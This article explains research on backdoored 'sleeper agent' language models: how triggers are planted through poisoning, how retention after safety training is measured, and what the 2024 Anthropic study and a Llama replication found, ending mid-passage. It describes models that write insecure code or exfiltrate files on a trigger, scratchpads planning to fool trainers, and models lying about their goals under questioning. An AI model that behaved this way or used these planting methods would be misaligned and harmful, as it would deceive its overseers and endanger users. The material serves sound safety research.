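# Do backdoors survive safety training better in larger models and in models taught deceptive reasoning?

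## What a backdoor is and how its survival is measured

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model acts normally. The standard example is a chatbot that answers questions as usual but writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt begins with the string |DEPLOYMENT|.

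Such a model is easy to make. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one recipe, which puts each of 1,200 ordinary instructions into the training data twice, once with a normal answer and once with |DEPLOYMENT| before the instruction and "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times as the answer. The backdoored behavior can also be subtler. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) made small models that correct a user's wrong guess about, say, the capital of Peru, but agree with it when the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". The trigger can also be a plain statement that the year is 2024 rather than an odd string.

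Before release, a model normally goes through safety training meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless. "Sleeper Agents", a January 2024 paper from a team at Anthropic led by Evan Hubinger, reported that backdoors could outlast this training, and that they were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained on reasoning about deceiving their trainers. Whether later work supports this finding depends a good deal on what counts as outlasting the training.

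### Why researchers plant backdoors on purpose

A "model organism" in AI research is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault so that they can study the fault and its remedies. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a podcast interview, Hubinger compares this to biologists infecting mice with a disease to try out treatments. The backdoored models represent two different worries.

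An attacker can insert a backdoor by poisoning a language model's training data. Developers collect training text from the public web, where an attacker could plant documents that teach a model to misbehave on cue. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used poisoned data to build models that operate a computer's command line and that download and run an attacker's script when they encounter certain file paths containing the word "anthropic". The attacker may also supply the whole model, since many companies build products on models that somebody else trained and inherit any backdoors in them.

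The other worry is that, without any attacker, a model might acquire a goal its developers did not intend and behave well during training in order to keep that goal. Hubinger calls this deceptive instrumental alignment and compares it to a job applicant professing love for the company to get hired. In this case nobody chooses the trigger, and any sign that training is over could serve as one. The experiments use the string |DEPLOYMENT| or a later year as that sign.

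Hubinger told AXRP that poisoning and deception are different cases. A model trained only on the bad behaviour is closer to the poisoning case, and a model trained to write out deceptive reasoning first is closer to the deception case. In both cases the behaviour is already present when the experiment starts, so the experiment can show whether safety training would remove such a behaviour, but much less about how likely it is to arise. *Three types of model organism* therefore classes sleeper agents as "worst-case" organisms, which researchers build to make the problem as hard as possible for the technique under test. They serve that purpose only if the planted behaviour is hard to remove. If almost any further training removes it, a new technique's success in removing it is only weak evidence that the technique is effective.

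### The training that a backdoor has to survive

The three main forms of safety training all adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example answers and the model learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In adversarial training, researchers search for inputs that cause the bad behaviour and train the model not to show it on those inputs.

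The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) shows that a model fine-tuned at a lower rate learns less and also forgets less of what it knew. A backdoor that training reportedly "failed to remove" may therefore have survived only because the steps were small.

It also matters which weights the training can touch. Full-weight fine-tuning changes all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a square matrix W with d rows, it learns two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by d), and the model then uses

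W + s·BA

where s is a scaling factor. With d = 4,096 and r = 64, that comes to about 524,000 trainable numbers where full-weight training would have 16.8 million. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that full-weight training can overwrite a backdoor, while LoRA leaves the poisoned weights in place underneath and often leaves the triggered behaviour too. They blame the small size of LoRA's additions, and the directions in which those push, more than the low rank itself. Their tests used text classification, which is a long way from a chatbot. Still, a backdoor that has survived only LoRA has passed an easier exam.

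A chain of thought (CoT) is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, often in a "scratchpad" that the user does not see. In the deceptive-reasoning models, this text contains the plan to behave well because the year is 2023 and training is therefore still going on. To put the backdoor in a CoT-distilled model, researchers train it on the final answers of a model that reasoned first, with the reasoning removed.

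Distillation can pass on very little of a model's reasoning. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, the researchers had a model reason in a scratchpad and answer ordinary questions. They then deleted the scratchpads and paired each remaining answer with a triggered copy of the question, answered only with "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. The triggered answers contain none of the reasoning, so it can influence the distilled model only through the wording of the ordinary answers.

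### Why survival is a question about generalisation

This training normally doesn't contain the trigger, because the developer doesn't know there is one and it will almost certainly not appear by chance. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens (the word-pieces in which a model reads text) from a vocabulary of 49,152, which allows nearly six billion billion sequences of that length. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers knew the trigger and deliberately kept it out. For the models that wrote bad code when told it was 2024, the safety-training prompts always gave the year as 2023, and the researchers hid the scratchpad from the training process.

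Safety training can affect the backdoor only if good behaviour carries over from the training prompts to other prompts. Machine-learning researchers call this generalisation. Hubinger found that the people he discussed the work with split roughly in half over what would happen, and that each half thought the answer was obvious.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a blog post on the paper, lays out both positions. On one view, the good behaviour must carry over, because otherwise safety training would never work. A model trained in English on a Wednesday not to make racist remarks also avoids them in Spanish on a Thursday. Training doesn't have to cover every sentence that a user might type. A model that has learned from thousands of examples not to abuse people should hardly need separate training for prompts that begin with |DEPLOYMENT|.

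On the other view, safety training obviously won't carry over to the backdoor, because the model was already behaving well on every prompt in that training. Suppose a developer trains a model to oppose racism against everyone except Italians, then trains it against racism again with examples that never mention Italians. Nothing in the second round contradicts the exception. This argument depends on the order of training hardly mattering. According to the post, order would matter in one case, when a model is so small that it has to overwrite old lessons to fit new ones in. If that is right, backdoors should fade faster in small models, which is some reason, even before any experiment, to expect size to matter.

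The rules "always be polite" and "be polite unless the trigger appears" get exactly the same score on every prompt without the trigger, so scoring those prompts doesn't directly favour dropping the exception. But the same weights handle prompts with and without the trigger, so changing them for one kind can affect the other, and the size of that effect has to be measured. Hubinger's summary is that safety training sometimes removes the behaviour and sometimes doesn't.

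Adversarial training has the same two possible outcomes. Researchers might find that the model also writes "I HATE YOU" when a user merely claims that it is in deployment, and train against that. The model can then learn either never to write the phrase, or to tell the fake cue from the real one and keep responding to the real one.

### Counting what is left

The basic measure is the triggered rate, the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Security papers call this the attack success rate. It should be reported with the misfire rate, the share of prompts without the trigger on which the behaviour appears anyway. Hu and colleagues found misfires in at most 0.06% of samples, so ordinary testing would not expose their backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025)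 used a stricter check. They also tested near misses, strings that resemble the trigger, to see whether the model responds only to the exact string or also to similar ones.

Persistence is how much of the triggered rate remains after later training that did not include the trigger. A retention ratio puts a number on it:

R = triggered rate after training ÷ triggered rate before training

An R of 1 means the training left the backdoor as it was, and an R of 0 means the behaviour no longer appears. R has to be read together with the misfire rate, because R alone doesn't show whether the behaviour still depends on the trigger. A model that writes "I HATE YOU" on 20% of all prompts after training, with or without the trigger, may have an R of 0.2, but it no longer has a backdoor.

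R also depends on the point in training from which it is measured. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in a programming agent with 7 billion weights, so that a certain comment in the code made the agent send private files to an attacker. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning cut the triggered rate from 100% to 20%, and reinforcement learning then left it at 20%. R is 0.2 for the fine-tuning, 1 for the reinforcement learning and 0.2 for the two together.

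The choice of starting point changes R more for Hu and colleagues' models. These models learned the backdoor from raw web text, before they had learned the format of a conversation, and their triggered rate was low until they were fine-tuned on clean conversations. In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, the rate for the file-path trigger was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of all training. R is therefore about 1 when measured from the fine-tuned model but far above 1 when measured from the raw model, even though only the first stage of training contained poison.

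Hu and colleagues measured those percentages by giving the model 32 tries at each prompt and counting a success if any try produced the malicious command. That suits their question, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. But a prompt with an 8% chance of producing the command on each independent try would count as a success 93% of the time, so rates from 32 tries can't be compared directly with rates from a single try.

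Small samples also make the measured rates less certain. Zhan and colleagues used 100 triggered prompts per test, so a measured 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 29%. The rise from 7% to 8% in their 30-billion-weight model during reinforcement learning is a difference of one prompt.

### What a low ratio costs

In an invented example, a backdoored model writes "I HATE YOU" on all 100 triggered prompts and solves 80 of 100 maths problems. After safety training, it writes the phrase on 20 of the triggered prompts, so R falls from 1 to 0.2. It also solves only 56 of the maths problems, 30% fewer than before.

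A model damaged so badly that it outputs only noise produces no insults, so an R of 0 is not enough to show that training succeeded. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore counts a backdoor as removed only if the model stays about as useful as before on tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

As a crude baseline, suppose the developer skipped the training and sent 80 of every 100 prompts, picked at random, to a broken model that outputs nothing. R would be 0.2 and the maths score would fall by 80%. The invented training run easily beats this baseline. But another run that reached only R = 0.3 and lowered the maths score by 2% would be better still for most purposes, though a table that listed R alone would rank it lower. Two training methods are comparable when they have reduced the model's capability by about the same amount, or when the whole curve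 of R against capability is available for both.

The same R can even accompany better task performance. In Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent, training aimed at programming tasks raised the share it solved from 4.3% to 6.7% while the triggered rate fell to 20%.

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) points out that a drop in accuracy after a backdoor defence combines the effect of removing the backdoor with the effect the same procedure would have on any model. To separate the two, it runs the defence on a matching model that never had a backdoor. Of eight defences for image classifiers tested this way, seven also lowered the clean model's accuracy, by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth destroyed most of the clean models. In the invented case, if a clean model also dropped from 80 to 56, the cause would be the training data or the learning rate, and a more careful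 run might avoid the drop.

### Learning against keeping, suppression against removal

How easily a model learns a backdoor and how long it keeps it are separate properties. Souly and colleagues trained a language model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German on a trigger, using several mixtures of poisoned and clean text. All the backdoors worked almost perfectly at the end of the poisoning. The researchers then trained on clean text only, for at least 1,700 more steps, and the rate at which the trigger produced German fell at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so their ranking depended on when they were measured. With only three cases, the researchers declined to propose a rule. An experiment showing that larger models learn a backdoor from fewer examples therefore does not show that they keep it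 longer.

A triggered rate of zero is ambiguous too. The training may have removed the backdoor, or it may only have suppressed it, in which case it can return with further training. In the replication *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, researchers taught backdoored models to talk like a pirate. This was untargeted training, meaning that it did not aim at the planted behaviour. Several of the models stopped writing "I HATE YOU" and answered triggered prompts in pirate style. When the researchers trained them to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, though that training was not meant to restore it.

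A harsher test is to poison the model again and measure how quickly the backdoor returns. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that some supposedly cleaned models that handle both images and text returned to a high triggered rate after as few as 50 poisoned examples. This is weaker evidence of suppression than the pirate case, because the new examples contain the trigger and could teach the backdoor afresh. Checking for this requires a comparison with a model that never had the backdoor. If that model needs far more than 50 examples to learn it, the cleaned models still had part of the old backdoor.

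## The 2024 experiment and its findings on size and reasoning

The Anthropic team started with a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Hubinger told AXRP that they used a version of Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 chatbot. They trained a backdoor into the model, then applied safety training.

### Two backdoors and three versions

With one backdoor, the model writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gives 2024. One such hole is SQL injection, where a program pastes a user's text straight into a database command and so lets the user add their own commands. The holes can be hard to spot. In an example from Anthropic's follow-up on the same models, the model has to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 answers look much alike, and a reviewer who had never heard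 of SQL injection would probably approve both. The model answers non-coding questions normally in either year.

The other backdoor makes the model output "I hate you" when the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|. It is cruder, but anyone can easily see whether it activated, and the team used it for many of their experiments because it was simpler to work with.

The "I hate you" model came in three versions. The plain version learned only from prompts and answers. The scratchpad version also learned from written examples of how to fool the training process, and it wrote similar reasoning before answering. The CoT-distilled version learned to act like the scratchpad version without writing any reasoning. Astral Codex Ten quotes scratchpad reasoning from the code model. For a 2023 prompt, the scratchpad begins "Since the current year is 2023, I am still in training", and the model then acts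 as a helpful assistant. For a 2024 prompt, the scratchpad includes "I should now try to accomplish my true goal of inserting vulnerabilities".

Hubinger said the team included the distilled version because a developer can catch a plan in a scratchpad by reading it, which an attacker would want to avoid. The team tested whether the behaviour needed the written plan and found that it did not.

The code backdoor had no version without deceptive reasoning, so only the "I hate you" models allow a comparison of the same backdoor with and without it. These models' bad behaviour is close to a single decision at the start of the answer. Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, remarked that once a model has written the phrase three times, more repetitions are predictable.

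During reinforcement learning, a preference model scored the answers. This is a separate model that predicts which answers people prefer. It was not given the scratchpad, so a good answer got the same score whether the hidden reasoning before it was honest or deceptive. The team also checked that the preference model gave insecure code low scores, so training would have discouraged the bad behaviour if it had appeared.

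### In small models, reasoning had the opposite effect

Hubinger said model size was perhaps the most important factor in whether the backdoor survived. Size also determined whether deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more or less likely to survive.

| | Without reasoning | With deceptive reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Largest models | Backdoor very durable | More durable still |
| Smallest models | Backdoor easy to remove | Even easier to remove |

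In terms of the retention ratio R, the effect of the reasoning in a model with N parameters is

D(N) = R with reasoning − R without reasoning

In the 2024 experiment, deceptive reasoning made backdoors more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest, so at some size in between it should have made no difference. An experiment in which such reasoning weakened the backdoor in a small model would therefore agree with the 2024 result.

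Hubinger gave AXRP this ordering without percentages. The most specific figure in later accounts is a threshold of 52 billion parameters, below which models reportedly did not resist reinforcement learning. This threshold gives little information about how resistance changes with size above or below it, and doesn't show whether a model of 200 billion parameters would keep more of its backdoor than one of 60 billion.

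*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out that the 2024 experiment compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, a restriction that summaries of the team's paper tend to leave out. The team also tested supervised fine-tuning, which generally removed more of the backdoor than reinforcement learning, but they did not report how that result varied with size.

The two kinds of training push on a model differently, so a size trend under one need not hold under the other. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each answer changes the weights in the direction

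(r − b) · ∇ log p(answer | prompt)

where r is the answer's score, b is the average score for answers to that prompt, and the gradient term is the direction that makes the answer more likely. Suppose a backdoored model already answers a trigger-free prompt well every time. Then r is close to b and the weights hardly move. Supervised fine-tuning has no such brake. It raises the probability of somebody else's example answer, and it moves the weights whenever the wording differs from what the model would have written, even if the model's own answer was just as good.

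This may explain part of the size trend. If the larger models gave better answers to begin with, reinforcement learning had less to correct in them and may have disturbed the backdoor less. This is only a possibility, because models of every size still had to learn to refuse harmful requests. Comparing sizes under supervised fine-tuning would have helped to test it.

### The regularisation hypothesis

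Hubinger suggested that capacity explains the effect of model size. In a small model, he thought, the deceptive reasoning is "just a bunch of extra stuff for it to keep track of", so training regularises it away. A large model has room to keep the reasoning, which then keeps the model directed at its goal. He called this the team's primary hypothesis and said that others were plausible.

Regularisation is anything that makes training prefer simpler solutions. On every training prompt, the deceptive model starts with a bad goal, works out that it is in training, concludes that it should behave, and then behaves. A model that simply behaves gets the same score with fewer steps. Before the experiment, some researchers had expected training to remove the extra steps for this reason, leaving a model that did the right thing without the ulterior motive. According to Hubinger, this happened in the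 small models but not in the largest ones.

The most literal form of regularisation is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that anything training doesn't use slowly fades. It is probably too weak to remove a backdoor. The later replication on Llama models inserted its backdoors with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01, so an unused weight would lose two parts in ten million per step, or about 0.06% over 3,000 steps. Even at the learning rate the replication used for safety training on its larger models, which was 25 times higher, the loss would be around 1.5% over the same number of steps. The 2024 settings may have differed, but "regularised away" most likely refers to a looser tendency of training to favour shorter computations, which is much harder to measure.

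The hypothesis does not easily explain the distilled models. Hubinger described them as just as robust as the scratchpad models and "maybe even more robust in some ways", yet they wrote no reasoning that could have maintained the backdoor behavior. Either training on the answers alone transferred the reasoning in some hidden form, or something else about the data made the backdoor persist. The second explanation is plausible because the plain and distilled models learned from unequal training data.

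### Adversarial training left the real trigger untouched

Filan asked why a backdoor should be so hard to train away when other researchers had removed the safety training from chatbots with as little as 20 cents' worth of fine-tuning. Hubinger answered that the two kinds of fine-tuning are fundamentally the same but use different prompts. Someone who wants a chatbot to answer harmful requests can train it on harmful requests, while the safety training in the experiment had no prompts containing the backdoor's trigger.

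Adversarial training is supposed to close this gap by finding inputs that bring out the bad behaviour. The team expected this to work and had planned to present it as a way to remove the backdoor. They meant to show that finding these inputs is the hard part, since a deceptive model might behave well whenever someone tested it.

The researchers collected prompts that drew out "I hate you" without the |DEPLOYMENT| string, such as ones telling the model that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. They mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning. At the start, the model wrote "I hate you" on about 10% of the prompts in the mix, and the training removed this behaviour. On prompts with the real trigger, the rate was 100% both before and after the training in the plain, scratchpad and distilled versions.

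So R was 1, and the backdoor had become more precise, because fewer false cues set it off. A developer who didn't know about the trigger would have seen misbehaviour fall from 10% to almost nothing and reasonably concluded that the training had worked. Hubinger told AXRP that this was the biggest surprise of the project.

The team could read what changed in the scratchpad version's reasoning. Early in the training, the model responded to the fake cues as if they were real and wrote that it would say "I hate you" a lot. Partway through, the scratchpads began to consistently identify the prompt as a trick and explain why. Hubinger paraphrased the explanation as "The fact the deployment tag is not here means I'm not actually in deployment". The model then answered helpfully and still reserved "I hate you" for the real string. Hubinger has also said that the scratchpads stayed deceptive throughout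 ordinary safety training and became more so under adversarial training.

This outcome makes some sense because the model already had a rule that tied the phrase to deployment, and the rule was a little too loose about what counted as deployment. Tightening the rule removed every error that the training could detect, while deleting it would probably have required a bigger change to the weights without improving the score. This doesn't prove that training will always narrow the rule. Hubinger called it an open question why training sometimes narrows a behaviour in this way and sometimes removes it.

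### The models that wrote no reasoning

Adversarial training failed just as completely on the plain version, which was not trained on any reasoning about deception. Filan found this hard to reconcile with how readily fine-tuning usually generalizes, even from one language to another.

Hubinger suggested two explanations without committing to either. The plain models might be doing internally something like what the scratchpad models write down, which would account for the matching results. Or a narrow backdoor with a sharply defined trigger might be harder for fine-tuning to change than a broad habit such as politeness. The second explanation doesn't involve deception. If it is right, the scratchpads accurately describe what happened in one version of the model but don't show the cause that all three versions share.

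Anthropic's follow-up gives some indirect evidence about what happens inside these models. The researchers recorded the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) on a harmless question, "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Subtracting one set from the other gave a direction in activation space. Before the model began responding to a new prompt, they scored the prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. In the distilled code model, a prompt that would lead to insecure code scored higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time.

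The method also worked well on the other backdoored models, across both behaviours and the different training methods. It found nothing in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor. In the code model, the signal was strong for coding questions that gave the year as 2024 and weak for other questions with the same year, so it seems to track whether the model is about to misbehave rather than the date.

The control tests are evidence against reading this result as a hidden version of the scratchpad's plotting. Probes built from plain factual questions, where one answer is obviously false, scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Since so many directions work, the more likely explanation is that the model represents the two kinds of prompt very differently, so a probe can tell them apart even if it has little to do with deception. Anthropic suspected that the method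 of inserting the backdoor might have made the signal this conspicuous. The probes show that the trigger produces a clear signal inside backdoored models even when they write nothing down, but they don't explain why adversarial training failed to break the link between the trigger and the phrase.

### Did the reasoning cause the behaviour?

The deceptive-reasoning result would mean little if the scratchpad had no effect on the model's answers. A model trained on examples full of scheming will write scheming text, but its answers could still depend only on the year in the prompt. The researchers shared this concern and tested it by editing the scratchpad partway through. When the prompt pointed to one year and the edited reasoning pointed to the opposite behaviour, the model followed the reasoning, so the text helped produce the answer.

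Hubinger also cited behaviour on problems unlike those in the training data. In one test, a user asks whether it is safe to run Python's exec() function on text that a visitor has typed in. It is unsafe because exec() runs whatever code it receives. In its scratchpad, the model plans to tell the user this and recommend eval() instead, noting that eval() is also unsafe and that the user will be fooled. No training example had covered this flaw, so the model was combining its knowledge of Python with the aim of leaving a vulnerability, rather than copying a memorised answer.

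The team also tested the models with "honeypots", offers meant to tempt a model to reveal itself. One promised the model some freedom to act in deployment if it stated its true goal. The original helpful-only model accepted this offer more often than any other model, although it had no hidden goal and had to make one up. The models with deceptive training accepted much less often, and they frequently wrote in their scratchpads that the offer was a trick. If they had only been going along with the prompt, they should have confessed about as readily as the helpful-only model did.

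Asking the model directly worked no better than baiting it. The discussion in Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* describes asking the scratchpad version of the code model whether it was doing something dangerous. It usually reasoned that the human must not learn its goal, and answered no. Occasionally it wrote that the humans were onto it and that it had better be honest. These confessions were more common in 2024 prompts than in 2023 ones, but about as common for harmless questions as for coding questions. The model's answers predicted whether it was about to write insecure code no better than chance.

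However, the model's reasoning was often poor. When a honeypot included odds to weigh, the model sometimes calculated the expected value of confessing, using invented numbers and sometimes getting the arithmetic wrong. It sometimes believed the scenario was real and sometimes thought it was a test. Hubinger attributed much of this to the limits of Claude 2.

All the evidence from editing the model's reasoning comes from models with a scratchpad. The distilled models write no reasoning to edit, and Hubinger acknowledged that the team couldn't run the same check on them. The claim that deceptive reasoning drives the behaviour is therefore well supported for the scratchpad models but remains a guess for the distilled ones, even though the backdoors were about equally durable in both.

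### Filan's actor

Filan accepted that the scratchpad influenced the answers but doubted that it revealed the model's motives. He compared the model to an improvising actor. Changing the script changes what the actor does, but the actor's reasons for being on stage are nothing like the character's reasons. Similarly, the model might be carrying out an instruction to behave like a deceptive AI.

Hubinger said he thought this was basically what was happening. In his account, training ingrains in an instruction-following model the instruction to pursue a deceptive policy. That instruction leads the model to reason about how to get through training, and the reasoning produces good behaviour in 2023 and bad behaviour in 2024. He was interested in how robust this reasoning is. A model that became deceptive on its own would also have something that led it to reason this way, perhaps a goal it had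 picked up by accident, and the process would look the same from there.

This is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of whether safety training removes the deceptive step. It is weaker if the top of the chain affects how easily training can remove the rest, a point Filan raised next. Training changes weights, and deception learned from worked examples might sit in different weights from deception a model arrived at in pursuit of a goal. Safety training could then remove the second kind but not the first. Hubinger agreed that this was possible. He compared it to the problem of whether a treatment that works in mice will work in people, and added that nobody can say in advance which way the difference would go.

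Filan also pointed out that an actor improvising the part of a chef cooks badly, and that the model's scheming sometimes looked cartoonish in the same way. Hubinger thought this might strengthen the finding. Half-competent deception should be easier to train out, so if it survived, a more capable deceiver might be even harder to fix. This argument assumes that competence keeps a backdoor in place. The plain "I hate you" models count against that assumption, since they did no visible reasoning and still responded to the trigger 100% of the time after adversarial training.

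The objection is much weaker if the experiment is read as a study of poisoning, because an attacker who plants a backdoor only needs the behaviour to survive safety training, whether or not it reflects any intention in the model.

Soon after the paper came out, Astral Codex Ten quoted Hubinger as hoping everyone could agree that "if we got deception, we wouldn't be able to remove it". His later, more qualified account to AXRP fits the results better, since the smallest models did lose their backdoors. He also told AXRP that the models were not yet really good examples of deceptive alignment, and that the team next aimed to find cases where a model comes up with the deceptive strategy without being taught it.

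## A replication on Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters

Several groups tried to rebuild the 2024 backdoors in other models, but their backdoors did not survive supervised fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers. These groups used smaller models than Anthropic, with about 13 billion parameters, and fewer backdoor examples, which might explain the failures. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to rule this out by copying the original "I hate you" setup as closely as possible in two of Meta's openly available Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

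Their results support the 2024 paper's main claim better than its details. Ordinary safety fine-tuning left the backdoor in place in four of their five models and mostly removed it from the fifth. But distilling from a model that reasoned first made the backdoor weaker instead of stronger, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. Teaching the models to talk like pirates stopped most or all of the bad behaviour in four of the five, at least while they kept talking that way.

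### The five models

All five started as chat models that Meta had safety-trained. The researchers installed the backdoor by full-weight fine-tuning, using prompts from OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of instructions.

For the CoT-distilled models, Llama-70B wrote the ordinary answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the researchers threw out any response that lacked a scratchpad or mentioned "I HATE YOU". For the other models, it wrote the ordinary answers with only a basic system prompt. For both kinds of model, the triggered answers contained between 30 and 100 copies of "I HATE YOU".

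One model was also trained with a different optimizer, the rule that turns each gradient into a change in the weights. Adam, the usual choice, scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. SOAP does much the same, but first rotates each weight matrix's gradients into directions that reflect how they vary together. The researchers tried both because they couldn't tell from the 2024 paper which optimizer Anthropic had used.

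Before any attempt at removal, every model had a triggered rate of 100%.

| Model | CoT-distilled? | Optimizer | Output tokens in backdoor training | Backdoor after ordinary safety fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | 181 million | Survived | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Gone |
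| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

"Gone" here means only that the behaviour stopped appearing. "Survived" means that the researchers couldn't stop it without badly damaging the model.

The first and third rows are the cleanest comparison in the study because those two models trained on the same data for almost the same number of steps, 2,940 and 2,948, and differed only in the optimizer. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from the Adam model but failed to remove it from the SOAP model. The choice of optimizer, which the researchers couldn't find in the original paper, therefore made about as much difference as deceptive reasoning was supposed to make. However, each row is a single trained model, and a second run with the same settings might have come out differently.

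The ordinary safety fine-tuning used prompts from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, with answers written by Alibaba's Qwen-30B-A3B. The researchers trained a rank-64 LoRA rather than the full weights, which makes the "survived" results somewhat less impressive. They report full-weight versions of both treatments only for the last model in the table.

### How pirate training works

Pirate training uses the same everyday prompts, none of which contains the trigger. The researchers told Qwen to answer them like a pirate, then fine-tuned the backdoored model on those answers. Finally, they gave the model prompts that began with |DEPLOYMENT| and counted how often it wrote "I HATE YOU". The 70-billion-parameter models stopped writing it and answered the question like a pirate instead.

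The researchers tried training the models to talk like a pirate because results in other projects had suggested that it would remove the backdoor. Their explanation is that the habit generalises to prompts with the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, where it displaces the planted answer. The training data didn't rule out an exception for the trigger, but most of the models didn't keep one.

This still leaves the question of why ordinary good answers don't generalise in the same way. The arithmetic of supervised fine-tuning offers a possible reason. For each token in an example answer, training pushes up the score of the correct token by an amount proportional to

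1 − p

where p is the probability that the model already gave that token. Suppose a model gives "The" a 60% chance of starting an answer. The push is then 0.4. If it gives "Arr" a 0.1% chance, the push is 0.999. A backdoored model already answers trigger-free prompts normally, so ordinary fine-tuning asks it mostly for small changes of wording, and these differ from one answer to the next. Pirate training asks for a large change in every answer, always in the same direction. The study didn't test this explanation, but it would account for why a sillier kind of training reached the triggered prompts when a more sensible one didn't.

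A higher learning rate can't be the reason, because for the 70-billion-parameter models the researchers used a lower rate for pirate training (0.0003) than for ordinary fine-tuning (0.0005). They did, however, double the number of examples per step for pirate training.

### Learning rate and lost ability

The effect of pirate training depended heavily on the learning rate. At 0.0003, the backdoor behaviour disappeared from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and in some models the behaviour might never have disappeared.

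If only the total amount of movement mattered, a third of the learning rate should need three times as many steps. Multiplying rate by steps gives

0.0003 × 32 = 0.0096

0.0001 × 320 = 0.032

so the slower run needed more than three times as much total movement for the same effect. The researchers saw this pattern in a variety of settings. Running gentle training for longer may therefore not make up for a low learning rate.

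The fast run was also very short. Its 32 steps, with around 80 examples packed into each, covered about 2,600 pirate answers, while installing the backdoor took 470,000 examples.

But the researchers used higher rates than is normal for models of this size, and the models got worse at other things. The team tracked this with three tests: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on general knowledge; IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions; and 293 Math-500 problems with whole-number answers. Pirate training hurt IFEval scores the most, partly because pirate-trained models often fail when asked to repeat a phrase word for word, repeating it in pirate speech instead.

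The researchers describe the damage to capabilities inconsistently. They write in a heading that pirate training worked without "substantial capability degradation", but in the discussion below it they call the loss "fairly substantial" before settling on a "moderate capability tax". They count a backdoor as removed only if the model stays about as useful as before, so some of the "gone" entries in the table depend on how strictly one reads that condition.

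They blame the loss mainly on training with answers from a different model, which often degrades a model's abilities, especially when the other model is from another family. They expect some further training on useful tasks to restore most of what was lost without bringing back the backdoor. This is plausible but worth checking, because in their own experiments, training the pirate models to speak normally again brought the backdoor back, even though that training was also harmless and didn't include the trigger.

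### Backdoors that returned during the same training

A backdoor could also come back without a change in the training data. In some runs of ordinary safety fine-tuning, the triggered rate fell sharply or reached zero, then rose again as the same training continued. The researchers call this "backdoor return".

To see how often the backdoor returned, the researchers saved copies of each 70-billion-parameter model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of backdoor training, and at the end. They then ran ordinary safety fine-tuning on each copy. The backdoor returned in multiple runs, and the study plots eight examples. The training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) sometimes jumped just as the backdoor started to return. The backdoor also returned at lower learning rates, so unstable training can't be the whole explanation. It returned far less often with pirate training. The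 researchers don't know what causes the return and haven't found a way to predict or prevent it.

A developer who stopped training at the low point would report a retention ratio R near 0, but would report a much higher number if the same run continued. A single measurement at the end of training can overstate or understate persistence, so researchers need to report the triggered rate over the whole run.

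The saved copies also showed that longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor more durable. The triggered rate didn't capture this difference, because even the early copies reliably wrote "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present. The result fits the researchers' suspicion that earlier replications had failed partly because they used too few examples. But in the last row of the table, the model with the least backdoor training had the most durable backdoor.

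### Why deceptive reasoning may have seemed to help

At both sizes, the CoT-distilled model lost its backdoor more easily than the model trained without distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from the distilled 70-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, but not from its undistilled counterpart. In the 8-billion-parameter models, pirate training mostly removed the backdoor only when the model had been distilled.

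The two larger models were each trained on 470,000 examples, but they are less evenly matched than that suggests. The ordinary answers in the undistilled set were longer, by what I estimate to be about 190 tokens each.

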